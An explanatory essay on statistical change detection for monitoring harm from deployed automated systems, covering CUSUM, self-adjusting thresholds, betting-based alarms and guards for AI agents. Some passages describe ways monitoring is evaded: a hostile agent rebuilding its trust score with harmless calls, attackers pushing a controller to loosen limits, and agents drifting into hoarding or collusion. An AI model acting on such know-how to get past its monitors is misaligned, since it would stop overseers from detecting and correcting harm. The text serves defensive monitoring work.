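Some monitors replace the fixed baseline with a recent average. This avoids false alarms from a wrong baseline estimate, but it can also hide a real increase in risk. Suppose the error rate starts at 2% and climbs by 0.1 percentage points a month, and the baseline is the average of the past three months. The average lags by a month and a half, so the current rate is never more than 0.15 points above it, even after 20 months, when the rate has doubled. With a baseline fixed at 2%, the rate would pass the reference value of 2.89% in the ninth month.

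The score-based CUSUM also has this problem, because it updates its estimate of the baseline with each new patient. If the risk changes after 200 patients and another 200 arrive before the alarm, half of the data in the estimate come from after the change. The proof that the chart will eventually detect a change assumes that the estimate has not moved too far by then. That assumption is reasonable for a sudden shift soon after the start, but less so for a slow one.

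A moving baseline works well for detecting sudden faults in a quantity that can change for legitimate reasons, such as the number of applications. Monitoring harm requires keeping the fixed baseline alongside the moving one.

### A threshold that adjusts itself

Another option is to leave the baseline alone and adjust the threshold automatically. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) does this for multi-agent systems, networks of AI agents that share resources and may drift into hoarding or collusion. It runs a CUSUM on a measure of such behaviour and changes the threshold slightly at every step. According to the paper's theorem, the long-run share of steps with a false alarm equals a chosen value α.

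The update printed with the theorem is

h_(t+1) = h_t + η_t(q_t − α),

where q_t is 1 if there is no alarm at step t and 0 if there is one. The step size η_t = t^(−0.6) shrinks over time. This rule raises the threshold after every quiet step and lowers it after an alarm, which is the wrong way round. As the threshold rises, quiet steps become more common, so it rises further. The share of false alarms tends to zero instead of α.

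For the benefits office, α would be 1/365 with daily steps. A threshold that starts at 5.9 would reach about 30 after one quiet year and 70 after ten. A doubling of the error rate would take about 19 days to detect after the first year and 44 days after the tenth, instead of three or four days. If the threshold ever fell below zero, every step would cause an alarm, and each alarm would lower the threshold further.

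The proof in the appendix uses yet another update, which lowers the threshold when alarms are more frequent than α and raises it when they are rarer. The threshold that gives the right false-alarm rate is at least an equilibrium of this update, but an unstable one, because a threshold that is slightly too high makes alarms too rare, and the update then raises it further. The proof nevertheless concludes that the threshold converges to this point.

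The pseudocode in the same paper has the correct sign. It adds η_t(1 − α) after an alarm and subtracts η_tα after a step without one, so too many alarms raise the threshold and too few lower it. This is a standard method that Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro introduced in 1951. The claimed rate is plausible for a healthy system with stable behaviour. The theorem therefore seems to hold for the pseudocode but not for the formula printed beside it, so the pseudocode is the version to implement.

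Alqithami states that the average detection delay is at most the threshold divided by the average climb per step. This bound also needs a correction because it leaves out overshoot. In the standard CUSUM tables quoted earlier, a threshold of 4 and a climb of 0.5 per step give a delay of 8.4, which is more than the bound of 8.

The experiments don't answer these questions. The median detection delay across the simulations with hostile agents was 71 steps, although the theoretical section gives an empirical median of 9. In one setting with ten agents, the complete system reduced harmful behaviour from 52% to 41%. But a version that only patched the agents' behaviour achieved the same reduction, and one that only detected changes achieved none.

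Even with the correct sign, the update pushes the alarm frequency towards α whether the system is healthy or not. Suppose α is 5%, so that a healthy office gets an alarm every 20 days. If the error rate doubles and nobody repairs the software, alarms at first come every few days, and each one raises the threshold. The threshold would settle near 32, which a statistic climbing by 1.59 a day takes 20 days to reach. The office would then get as many alarms as before the fault, even though the harm had doubled.

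The step size determines how soon the threshold adapts to a fault and hides it. With the paper's shrinking steps, a fault that begins after a year would take decades to be hidden, but the steps would also be too small for the threshold to follow any real change in normal conditions. A constant step of 0.5 would let the threshold follow such changes, but within about eight months, alarms about an unrepaired doubling would fall to one every ten days.

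An office that wants an adjustable threshold should therefore cap it and update it only with data from periods that an audit has confirmed as healthy. A cap of 8.2, the threshold that gives one false alarm in ten years, keeps the average detection delay after a doubling below five days.

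## Alarms that do not depend on a probability model

Even a capped threshold comes from a formula that assumes a known distribution, such as independent claims that each have a 2% chance of a harmful error. An office that measures harm in money, or whose risk varies from claim to claim, may have no such distribution. It may know only that the harm per claim lies between zero and some maximum, and that the expected harm should stay below a limit. The office can still build an alarm from these two facts, by betting against the hypothesis that the expected harm is below the limit.

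### Betting against a limit

Suppose the office also runs a small emergency-payment scheme. It caps the loss from a wrong decision at €1,000 and divides by the cap, so x_t lies between 0 and 1. Management claims that the expected harm is at most m = 0.1, or €100 per case. An imaginary gambler who doubts this starts with €1 and bets on every audited case. Each result changes the gambler's wealth to

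W_t = W_(t−1) × (1 + b(x_t − m)),

where b is the size of the bet. The gambler must choose b before seeing x_t, and must keep it between zero and 1/m so that wealth never becomes negative. With b = 2, a harmless decision costs 20% of the wealth, and a loss of €1,000 adds 180%.

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | €0 | €400 | €0 | €1,000 | €300 |
| x_t | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
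| Wealth multiplied by | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Wealth | 0.80 | 1.28 | 1.02 | 2.87 | 4.01 |

If management's claim is true, x_t − m averages zero or less, so the gambler cannot expect to profit, whatever the stake. This holds whether the harm consists of many small losses or a few large ones.

Jean Ville showed in 1939 that if such a gambler starts with €1 in a game that is fair at best, the chance that their wealth ever reaches €1/α is at most α. This result is known as Ville's inequality. For example, suppose the gambler stops on reaching €20. Average wealth can't exceed the initial €1, but if the chance of ever reaching €20 were more than 5%, those cases alone would push the average above €1. The office can therefore check the wealth after every case and raise an alarm at €20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one. Statisticians call such a guarantee anytime-valid.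 The €4.01 in the table is weak evidence, because the chance of reaching that amount could be as high as 25% even if the claim were true.

The claim has to hold for every case, given everything that happened before it. A weekly average of 2% is not enough if Mondays run at 3.2%, because the gambler can bet heavily on Mondays and profit even when the software has no fault. Correlation between days also matters. If it is 0.3 for neighbouring days, a day with 5% errors raises the next day's expected error rate to about 2.9%. The limit therefore has to be high enough to cover the days when properly working software makes more errors than usual.

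### How much to stake

For the benefit claims, where x_t is 0 or 1 and m is 2%, a bet of b = 1.02 multiplies the wealth by 2 for a harmful error and by 0.98 for a correct decision. These are the likelihood ratios for a rise from 2% to 4%, so the logarithm of the wealth is the CUSUM sum without the floor at zero. Betting extends the likelihood ratio to cases where the distribution of harm is unknown.

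The office should place a separate bet on each claim, even if all results arrive in the evening. A single bet on the day's share of errors multiplies wealth by less than x_t/m, so a day with eight errors in 200 claims cannot quite double it. Placing 200 separate bets on the same claims multiplies it by 4.9.

A gambler who doesn't know how bad a fault will be can split the money among several bet sizes, such as those suited to a rise in the error rate to 3%, 4% or 6%. Splitting it three ways divides the wealth by three at worst, which delays the alarm by about 0.7 days if the error rate doubles. The office has to add up the three accounts, because the guarantee would no longer hold if it picked whichever one had done best.

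### Two guarantees with the same threshold

Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, while an ARL0 bound limits only how often false alarms occur on average, so they can recur for as long as the system runs. With α = 5%, both can lead to a threshold of 20, so they are easy to confuse. Under Ville's guarantee, at least 95 of 100 healthy systems never raise an alarm, however long they run. With an ARL0 of 20 days, each of those systems could raise a false alarm about every 20 days.

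The stricter guarantee makes detection slow when a change comes late, because a gambler who began on the first day loses wealth while the system is healthy and must then win it back. A CUSUM without a floor has the same problem. If the error rate doubles after a healthy year, the wealth takes 294 days to reach 20.

### A new bet at every step

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this problem by starting a new bet of €1 at every step. Bets that began long ago have lost nearly everything by the time of a change, but one that begins on the day of the change has its full euro. An e-detector combines all these bets into one number. If L_t is the factor by which step t multiplies each bet, the office can either keep the largest bet or add them all up:

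- largest bet: M_t = L_t × max(M_(t−1), 1)
- sum of all bets: M_t = L_t × (M_(t−1) + 1)

The logarithm of the largest bet follows Page's CUSUM, except that the floor applies before the new evidence is added instead of after. The sum of the bets corresponds to the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. Either way, the office stores one number and raises an alarm when it reaches 1/α.

The guarantee holds because someone pays in €1 at every step, and the games are fair or unfavourable while the system is healthy. The average total wealth at a false alarm is therefore no more than the average number of euros paid in, which equals the average number of steps taken. Since the wealth at an alarm is at least 1/α, the average number of steps before a false alarm is also at least 1/α.

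The next table uses the audit counts from the step example, in which the error rate doubles on day 4. A new bet begins each morning, and every bet covers each of the day's 200 claims separately.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful errors found | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 8 | 12 |
| One bet from day 1 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 3.6 | 17 | 1,476 |
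| Largest bet | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 1.2 | 12 | 28 | 16 | 160 | 783 | 66,000 |
| Sum of all bets | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 1.7 | 27 | 67 | 39 | 401 | 1,963 | 167,000 |

A threshold of 365 guarantees an ARL0 of at least a year. With that threshold, the sum gives an alarm on day 8 and the largest bet gives one on day 9. The single bet passes its threshold of 20 on day 10.

The sum is never smaller than the largest bet, so at the same threshold it is never slower. Shin and colleagues recommend it when the distribution under normal conditions isn't known well enough to calculate a lower threshold for the largest bet. The difference is considerable if the office starts a new bet with every claim and sets the threshold at 73,000, the number of claims it audits in a year. After a doubling, the largest bet takes about 6.4 days to reach this threshold, the same as the CUSUM with Lorden's bound. The sum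 takes about 3.6 days, because many bets that began around the time of the change grow together. The CUSUM with an exactly calculated threshold took 3.3 days.

The office can also keep the stricter guarantee while starting new bets, as long as the stakes never total more than €1. For example, it could stake 1/(d(d + 1)) euros on day d. Later bets then start with very little money, so the detection delay grows with the logarithm of the system's age. The table assumes that the error rate doubles.

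| Monitor | Guarantee | Delay if the change comes after 1 year | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bet from the first day | At most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm | 294 days | 8 years |
| New bet every day, shrinking stakes | The same | 9 days | 12 days |
| New €1 bet with every claim, all added up | ARL0 of at least a year | 3.6 days | 3.6 days |

If the software has a fixed end date, a less demanding solution is available. Applying the argument about paid-in euros only up to step t shows that the chance of a false alarm by then is at most t divided by the threshold. For a 5% chance over five years, or 365,000 audited claims, the office needs a threshold of 7.3 million. It would then detect a doubling after about six and a half days, however late the change comes.

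Shin and colleagues demonstrated their method on basketball scores, which do not follow a convenient distribution. They tested whether the Cleveland Cavaliers' average points difference had risen from at most −1 to above 1, assuming only that no game would end with a difference of more than 80 points. With an ARL0 of at least 1,000 games, about twelve seasons, the e-detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned to the team.

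The method requires a limit for normal behaviour. An office monitoring for harm usually has one, because someone has approved it. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) extends the method to cases where the distributions before and after the change are both unknown and belong to the same class.

### The average since deployment

Work on anytime-valid monitoring of deployed models began with a different quantity, the average risk since deployment. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) compare this average with the risk before deployment plus a tolerance. They wanted an alarm that does not go off for harmless changes in the data and stays reliable under continuous monitoring.

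Podkopaev and Ramdas mainly use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with say 95% probability, contain the true value at every step. An ordinary 95% interval has this probability only on a single day chosen in advance, and if someone recalculates it daily for long enough, it will eventually miss the true value. For a constant risk, the analyst can build a confidence sequence directly by running one bet against each possible value and keeping the values whose bets haven't reached the threshold. For an average of changing risks, Podkopaev and Ramdas use a related bound that is narrower when past results predict new ones well.

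They also need an upper bound on the normal risk, and the choice of formula matters a great deal when harms are rare. Zhang and colleagues, whose prediction-powered monitor builds on this method, mention Hoeffding's inequality as one option. It adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the observed rate, where δ is the permitted chance of error and n is the number of cases. For 40 errors in 2,000 audits (2%) and δ = 2.5%, this adds 3.0 percentage points and gives an upper bound of 5.0%, so a doubling of the error rate to 4% would never raise an alarm. An exact binomial bound for the same data is 2.7%, because it accounts for the smaller variance of rare errors.

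The larger problem is dilution, which also slows Zhang and colleagues' monitor. Suppose the rate of harmful decisions is 2% for 1,000 days and then 4% for thirty days. The average since deployment is (1,000 × 2% + 30 × 4%)/1,030, or about 2.06%, although 600 more people have received a harmful decision than would have at 2%.

| | Expected value after the thirty days | Size of the rise |
|---|---|---|
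| Average since deployment | 2.06% | 1.9 standard deviations |
| Time-decayed score (γ = 0.9) | 3.92% | 8.4 standard deviations |
| CUSUM statistic | about 48 | Passed its threshold of 5.92 on day 4 |

With a tolerance of half a percentage point, the average would take 334 days at 4% to pass 2.5%, and almost 6,700 additional people would receive a harmful decision in that time. More audits or a tighter bound cannot shorten the wait, because the true average stays below the limit until then.

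An average since deployment is still the right measure for a contract that limits total harm over its whole term. To detect changes, later work compares different periods. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) checks whether estimates computed forwards from the start still agree with those computed backwards from the present. It also applies this method to harmful shifts, where the expected detection delay is shorter for larger rises in risk.

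### The current risk

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the claim that the risk has stayed within the limit at every step. The risk may jump, drift or fluctuate in any way, and successive cases may depend on each other. They use the betting formula above, start with one unit of wealth, and choose each bet from earlier results:

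b = (average harm − m)/(variance + (average harm − m)²).

The bet size b stays between zero and half its maximum. The formula for b approximates the bet that makes wealth grow fastest, but it sets b too low when errors are rare. If the average harm is 4% and the limit is 2%, the formula gives b = 0.52 instead of the optimal 1.02, and the logarithm of wealth grows about a fifth more slowly.

The formula can also reintroduce dilution through the size of the bet. Suppose the benefits software runs for 1,000 days at 1.5% and then jumps to 4%. The average harm stays below the 2% limit for another 250 days, and until then the gambler bets nothing. Timans and colleagues acknowledge that late changes take longer to detect, and add a sliding window that includes only recent results. An office using this method should use the window only to choose the bet. If it recalculates the wealth from the latest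 50 results, it starts a new game at every step, and Ville's inequality no longer limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

In one experiment, an image classifier trained on everyday objects and animals received a growing share of house-number photographs, which it was supposed to reject. Another used satellite images of changing land use, and a third used data from a ship turbine as it wore down. Each experiment had a risk limit of 10% and a permitted false-alarm probability of 10%, and was run 50 times at each of about 100 decision thresholds for the model. The table compares betting with a plain average of recent results, which raises an alarm as soon as it exceeds 10%, and with an older betting formula. Delays are measured in steps of one labelled case each.

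| Test and window | Plain average: delay | Plain average: settings with too many false alarms | Betting: delay | Older formula: delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, 50 steps | 77 | 71% | 349 | 833 |
| Satellite images, 365 steps | 137 | 3% | 239 | 329 |
| Ship turbine, 50 steps | 146 | 9% | 394 | 1,077 |

Neither betting method raised a false alarm in any of these runs. The plain average is faster partly because it has no margin for noise, and partly because the calculation counts an alarm before the change as a negative delay. It is also a poor substitute for Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, which uses a margin. The older formula is closer to their method, and the new formula clearly improves on the older one.

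With ten labelled cases per step, the betting delay in the first test fell from 349 steps to 176, but those 176 steps used 1,760 labels, about five times as many as before. Timans and colleagues average the ten results before each bet, which has the same drawback as a single daily bet on the benefit claims.

### How many loans, and which ones

A rise in risk can mean that harm has become more common everywhere, or that the model no longer identifies the risky cases. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) separates the two for models that predict mortgage prepayment, where a borrower repays early, often to refinance. When interest rates fall, many more borrowers prepay, so the model's predictions are too low even if it still ranks the borrowers correctly.

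Xu assumes that the log-odds of prepayment equal an intercept plus a slope times the log-odds the model predicted. The intercept moves the overall level, and the slope measures how strongly the predictions relate to the outcomes. Suppose the model gives two loans odds of 0.04 and 0.01, and exactly one of them prepays. With a slope of 1, the probability that it is the first loan is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01), or 80%. If a refinancing wave multiplies both odds by five, the probability is still 80%. If the slope drops to 0.5, the ratio of the odds shrinks from four to two, and the probability falls to 67%. Given the number of prepayments in a month, the probability that particular loans prepaid therefore depends on the slope but not the intercept.

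The study uses both kinds of guarantee, with α set to 5% for each. One monitor multiplies the monthly evidence that the slope has fallen below a fixed limit, and has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Another starts a new confidence sequence for the slope every month and raises an alarm when no slope value lies in all of them. Its mean time to a false alarm is at least 20 months.

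Xu applied them to 1.3 million American mortgages from Freddie Mac, with one model retrained every January and another frozen. In the test period from January 2016 to August 2025, a separate monitor of the overall level raised an alarm for both models in January 2018. The monitor with the fixed slope limit raised none. The monitor for any change in slope detected a fall for the frozen model in April 2018 and, in a supplementary run, a rise for the retrained model in August 2019. The two slope monitors' results are consistent because the frozen model's estimated slope over the whole period was 0.760, so the slope could change without coming near the fixed limit of 0.646.

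The 20-month guarantee is conservative. In simulations with a constant slope of 0.759, only 1.6% to 4.1% of the 116-month runs contained a false alarm, whereas almost all of them would have if false alarms came every 20 months.

The study also gives a reason to distrust dashboards that track ranking quality. When Xu kept the slope fixed and redrew which loans prepaid, the simulated data reproduced 70% of the monthly variance in the retrained model's AUROC during the test period (95% interval 48% to 100%). Much of the movement on such dashboards may therefore be unrelated to the model.

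This method still depends partly on a probability model, since it needs the logistic formula and independent loans within each month. The level monitor also assumes a slope of 1, but the estimated slopes were lower, so its alarms may partly reflect the slope. A lender could apply the same separation to defaults, but Xu did not test that.

### Calibrating an alarm for single outputs

Some systems need an alarm while a single answer is still in progress. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for text from language models. A second model, the verifier, scores the unfinished text for safety at each step, and the monitor stops generation when the score falls below a threshold.

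The threshold comes from earlier outputs with known labels. Suppose the operator has 200 safe outputs and permits false alarms on 5% of them. The simpler of two calibration methods chooses the highest threshold that satisfies (k + 1)/201 ≤ 5%, where k is the number of safe outputs it would stop, so it can stop at most nine. With fewer than 19 safe outputs, no threshold can meet the equivalent condition. This method controls the false-alarm rate on average over possible calibration sets. The other method is more cautious and keeps the rate below the limit for all but a chosen small share of those sets.

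An operator can instead calibrate the threshold on unsafe outputs to limit the share of missed detections. A single threshold generally can't meet both targets unless the verifier separates safe from unsafe text well. The monitors caught almost all harmful outputs on one dataset with a specially trained verifier, but fewer than 80% on another with a general-purpose verifier.

In tests on mathematical reasoning, the simple thresholds stopped wrong solutions about halfway through on average, earlier than two monitors based on betting. But the betting monitors caught more of the wrong solutions. Each monitor's average delay covers only the wrong solutions it caught, so a monitor that misses the difficult cases can look faster than it is. One betting monitor also exceeded its permitted false-alarm rate for one of the two language models when the limit was 5% or 10%. This monitor has to estimate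 the distribution of the scores before it can bet, so Ville's inequality limits its false alarms only to the extent that those estimates are right.

Calibration relies on new outputs resembling the labelled ones. A change in users or in the language model can break that assumption without any sign of it in the threshold. These monitors check individual answers, so they can't replace a monitor that tracks the error rate over time.

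### Is the guarantee worth the delay?

The anytime-valid methods had delays of hundreds of steps in these experiments, but much of that delay came from bets that began long before the change, or from requiring that a false alarm almost never happen. With a new bet started at every claim and an ARL0 of a year, the benefits office detects a doubling after 3.6 days instead of 3.3, so the guarantee itself adds only a few hours.

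If the office wants the guarantee to cover its bad days and its uncertainty about the baseline, it has to bet against a limit above 2%, and a higher limit makes the alarm slower. The table shows the delay after a rise to 4%, with the threshold still at 73,000.

| Limit | Delay |
|---|---|
| 2% | 3.6 days |
| 2.5% | about 6.5 days |
| 3% | about 13 days |

A CUSUM with a calculated threshold looks faster because it assumes the 2% baseline is correct. If the true baseline is higher or neighbouring days are correlated, false alarms become several times more frequent, as in the earlier examples, and the chart does not show this. Betting against a limit of 2% would fail in the same situations, because the claim being bet against would be false. To protect against them, the office has to set a higher limit with either method, and a CUSUM tuned to a rise from 2.5% to 4% needs 5.8 days, not much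 less than the bets.

Betting has only a modest practical advantage for yes-or-no errors, because the error rate alone determines the distribution of each result. The advantage is protection against dependence between results and against variation in the error rate below the limit.

The gain is larger when harm varies in severity. With the earlier severity weights, which give an average harm of 0.0038 per claim, a threshold calculated from a normal distribution would cause far too many false alarms. A well-chosen bet against a limit of 0.0038 detects a doubling of all errors after about a week. Its ARL0 guarantee holds even if the mix of minor and severe errors changes, as long as the expected harm stays within the limit.

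## Using the score and the test together, and responding to an alarm

The benefits office has three simple tools for its daily audit: Shewhart's limit on a single day, the time-decayed score, and CUSUM. The earlier examples ran them at different false-alarm rates, which favours whichever tool has the loosest threshold. For a fair comparison, the office can set each one to give a false alarm about every 13 months:

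- **Single-day limit:** raise an alarm if the audit finds 11 or more harmful errors.
- **Score:** use γ = 0.9 and raise an alarm above 2.58%.
- **CUSUM:** add the day's errors, subtract 6, replace a negative result with zero, and raise an alarm at 6.

Subtracting 6 errors a day sets the reference value at 3% instead of 2.89%, so an auditor can work in whole numbers. The office checks all three tools in the evening, so the CUSUM test raises an alarm slightly later than it would if it were updated after every claim. The score starts at 2% and the CUSUM statistic at zero.

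| | Single-day limit | Score | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time between false alarms | 395 days | about 400 days | 417 days |
| One day at 10%: chance of an alarm that day | 99% | 86% | 98% |
| One day at 6%: chance of an alarm that day | 66% | 15% | 54% |
| Lasting step to 4%: average delay | 5.6 days | about 4 days | 3.6 days |
| Additional harmful errors by then | 111 | about 80 | 71 |
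| Ramp of 0.1 points a week: average delay | about 8 weeks | about 6 weeks | about 7 weeks |
| Additional harmful errors by then | about 290 | about 130 | about 190 |

All three usually catch the spike to 10%, but by that evening 80 additional people have received a harmful decision. After the step, the score and the CUSUM raise their alarms less than half a day apart. The score is fastest on the ramp because this CUSUM tends to fall until the error rate passes 3%, which takes ten weeks. Before then, only a run of unlucky audits can trigger the CUSUM.

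In the noisy ten-day series, the lower limit moves the score's alarm from day 9 to day 8, the same day as CUSUM's. The single-day limit still doesn't trigger an alarm until day 10.

Lucas and Saccucci's extensive comparison also found that the two methods have similar average run lengths. In their worked example, the mean rises by about one standard deviation after the tenth observation. A time-decayed score and a CUSUM both raise an alarm at the 16th observation, while a Shewhart chart with the same false-alarm rate raises none in all 19.

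The office can therefore choose between the score and CUSUM for convenience. Managers can read the score as an error rate, and CUSUM gives a date for the change, so it makes sense to display the score and let CUSUM raise the alarms. If the office lets both raise alarms, it will get more false ones, but fewer than twice as many, because the same unlucky days push both upwards.

### Adding a single-day limit

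A score with a long memory reacts slowly even to a very large jump. In Lucas and Saccucci's tables, a score with γ = 0.9 needs 2.2 observations on average to detect a shift of four standard deviations, while a Shewhart chart needs 1.2. They therefore describe a combined chart, which raises an alarm if either the score or the latest observation is too high.

The benefits office could add a rule to its score that raises an alarm at 13 errors in a day. A healthy system reaches 13 only about once in 12 years, so the rule causes almost no false alarms. If the error rate spikes to 10% for one day, the rule increases the chance of catching it from 86% to 97%. For a one-day spike to 6%, the chance increases from 15% to 42%. The rule would not help the CUSUM in the table, because 12 errors in one day already take it from zero to its threshold, but it would help a CUSUM with a much higher threshold.

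Lucas and Saccucci also describe a "robust" version with the opposite purpose, which keeps occasional outliers from triggering an alarm. This suits a factory where an outlier may be a misread gauge. An office that monitors harm should be more careful about using it, since an outlier may be a day on which 80 more people than usual received a wrong decision.

### Checking the data and the grader

After an alarm, the office should first check whether the measurement is sound. Someone may have entered a batch twice, or auditors short of time may have picked suspicious claims instead of random ones. If an automated grader produces the verdicts, the anchor cases show whether it has changed.

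Human auditors may have become stricter. In the ten-day series, they found 36 errors from day 4 to day 8, few enough for a second auditor to review in a day or so. Reviewing only those errors would be misleading, because a second look at recorded errors can lower the count but never raise it. The auditor should also review some errors and some correct decisions from before the rise, without knowing which period each decision comes from.

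If the measurement is sound, an extra audit can show whether the rise was due to chance. Suppose the auditors check 1,000 new claims and treat 30 or more errors as confirmation. A healthy system would reach 30 about one time in 50, and a system with a 4% error rate would fall short about one time in 25. The claims must be new because the old ones were singled out by the alarm, which partly explains why they look bad.

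### Dating the change and looking for a cause

The office estimates that the trouble began the day after the CUSUM statistic was last zero. Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* applies a CUSUM to the first 16 observations from Lucas and Saccucci's example. The statistic is last zero at the tenth observation, which correctly dates the change to the 11th.

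The estimated starting day is often a few days off. In the ten-day series, the whole-number CUSUM is last at zero on day 4, so it gives an estimate of day 5, one day late. A reasonable range includes every starting day whose log-likelihood evidence is within 2 units of the largest value, since the data are at most about seven times less probable under those days than under the best one. For the alarm on day 8, this range runs from day 2 to day 5.

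Using the CUSUM statistic's last zero to date the start of a change can be badly wrong when the error rate rises gradually. The statistic keeps returning to zero while the error rate is below the reference value, so the last zero typically comes only a few days before the alarm, even though the rise began weeks earlier. A plot of the time-decayed score over the past three months is useful here because it will show the slow climb. An earlier reset can also mislead, since it sets the statistic to zero whatever the risk is.

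The office can search its records for an event in that range of dates, such as a software release, a new application form or a change in the entitlement rules. A match in timing is weak evidence if such events are frequent. If the vendor releases an update every week, a four-day range will contain a release more often than not. Running the previous version of the software on the same recent claims is a better test. If it correctly decides most of the claims that the current version got wrong, and makes few new mistakes, the release probably caused the errors.

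The office should also compare each group's error rate before and after the estimated date. If it looks at 20 groups, one or two will probably seem worse by chance, so it should check a suspicious group with new audits before acting. If errors rose in only one group, the office can respond more narrowly, for example by sending only claims from people with irregular incomes to caseworkers.

### Limiting the system

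Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* names three factors that determine how strong the controls on an AI agent should be: the stakes of its actions, whether those actions can be reversed, and what its design enables it to do. The paper's examples of irreversible actions include making payments, deleting data and sending messages. Controls can halt the system or pass the case to a person.

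The same factors apply to a benefits office. A wrong refusal is easy to correct before the letter goes out but difficult after an eviction. The office could keep paying approved claims automatically and have a caseworker confirm every refusal, which would limit the most damaging errors without stopping all 1,000 decisions a day.

To calculate the harm before and after this step, suppose the error rate doubles, CUSUM raises the alarm after 3.6 days, and the office takes two more days to check the data and decide. The caseworkers then prevent three quarters of the additional errors, and the repair takes another ten days.

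| Period | Days | Additional errors a day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the alarm | 3.6 | 20 | 71 |
| From alarm to containment | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| From containment to repair | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| All | 15.6 | | 161 |

Without the caseworkers, the total would be about 311. Better detection alone can't do as much, because even an instant alarm would prevent only 71 of those errors.

The office could also send refusals to caseworkers as soon as the alarm sounds and check the data afterwards. This would prevent 30 more errors in each real doubling. But if the software refuses 300 claims a day, each false alarm would cause 600 unnecessary reviews. With one real doubling in five years, the office would do about 2,700 reviews to prevent 30 harmful errors. Holding refusal letters for two days would take less work, if the office can do so.

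The people already harmed also need a remedy. In the 5.6 days before containment, the software made about 5,600 decisions, of which roughly 224 were harmful errors. About half of these errors would have happened at the baseline rate, but nobody can tell which ones, and the people they affected deserve a correction too. If the change may have begun two days earlier than estimated, the office has another 2,000 decisions to review.

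### When to reset

Montana State University's notes compare a time-decayed average with and without resets on 25 samples of piston-ring diameters. The average is outside its limits at seven samples without resets, but at only four if it restarts at the target after every alarm. Resetting removes repeated alarms about the same disturbance, which helps if someone has dealt with the disturbance.

The office should reset the CUSUM statistic only after repairing the fault or after an investigation shows that the alarm was false. If the office resets it after merely acknowledging the alarm, and the fault is still present, the reset only delays the next alarm.

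If the investigation finds no cause and the extra audit is inconclusive, the office can restart the statistic at half the threshold, the same head start it would use after a repair. It should record who reset the statistic, when, and why. It should not reset the time-decayed score, because that score is an estimate, and setting it back to 2% would display an error rate nobody has measured.

### Systems that act on the score

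Some AI agents take so many actions a minute that a person can't investigate each alarm. Several designs therefore use a score to change what the agent may do.

*QUADSENTINEL* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard for groups of agents that message each other and use software tools. The guard keeps a threat score for each agent with the same formula as the time-decayed risk score, where x_t is the estimated risk of the latest message or action. When an agent's score is high, the guard checks more facts about each action and adjusts how severe a rule violation must be before it blocks the action. A high score alone doesn't block the agent.

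Yang and colleagues tested the complete system on two benchmarks. On one of them, AgentHarm, they also tested it without the component that keeps the threat score. Without that component, the guard wrongly blocked 9.1% of safe tasks, up from 2.3%, and caught 81.8% of harmful tasks, down from 85.2%. These percentages are consistent with 88 tasks of each kind, which would mean six more wrong blocks and three more misses. The difference favours keeping a history of each agent's behaviour, but doesn't show that exponential decay is the best way to do it.

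### A trust score that recovers slowly

AgentCap, by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, checks every tool call an agent makes against a written policy. Each agent has a trust score t between 0 and 1, which starts at 0.8. A refused request or an abnormal result multiplies it by 0.7, and a normal result moves it 1% of the way towards 1:

- after an anomaly: t becomes 0.7t
- after a normal result: t becomes t + 0.01(1 − t)

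Three anomalies in a row reduce the score from 0.8 to 0.56, then 0.39, then 0.27. The agent loses permission to change data after the second anomaly. After the third, the system revokes all the agent's permissions and isolates it.

The two rules form a time-decayed average that gives a new anomaly more weight than a new normal result. After one anomaly, the agent needs 79 normal results to get its score back to 0.8. The paper's sample banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to transfer money, so a single anomaly blocks transfers until the score recovers.

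The score also has a long-run average that depends on how often anomalies occur. If a share a of results are anomalies, the expected gain and loss balance at

t = 0.01(1 − a)/(0.01(1 − a) + 0.3a).

Average trust is 0.77 when 1% of results are anomalous and 0.39 when 5% are. An agent that triggers a badly written rule once in 20 requests will therefore often lose write permission, even if it does nothing harmful. Recovery also depends on the number of results rather than on time, so a busy or hostile agent could regain trust in a few minutes by making 79 harmless calls.

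In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks hidden in the text that agents read, the share of successful attacks fell from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. These results are for the whole system, including its checks on where each instruction came from. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the trust score separately only by varying its settings in 23 ways. The system isolated the agent after one to ten anomalies, depending on the setting, but these counts follow from the formula. If each anomaly cuts the score by 10%, for example, the score first falls below 0.3 at the tenth, because 0.8 × 0.9^10 = 0.28. The experiment doesn't show how well the score distinguishes harmful agents from harmless ones.

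### Automation that can only tighten limits

RiskGate, described in *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026), is stricter. Its automated controller may keep the current limits, tighten them or stop the agent, but only a human operator may loosen them. This prevents an attacker from training the controller to become more permissive, and it would rule out the self-raising threshold that hid an unrepaired fault in the earlier example.

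When a controller responds to alarms automatically, the effects of false alarms accumulate. Suppose it cuts the software's share of claim decisions by a fifth after every alarm. With one false alarm every 13 months and no human intervention, the software would decide only a third of the claims after five and a half years, even though it never had a fault. A rule like this needs a fixed date for someone to review the limits.

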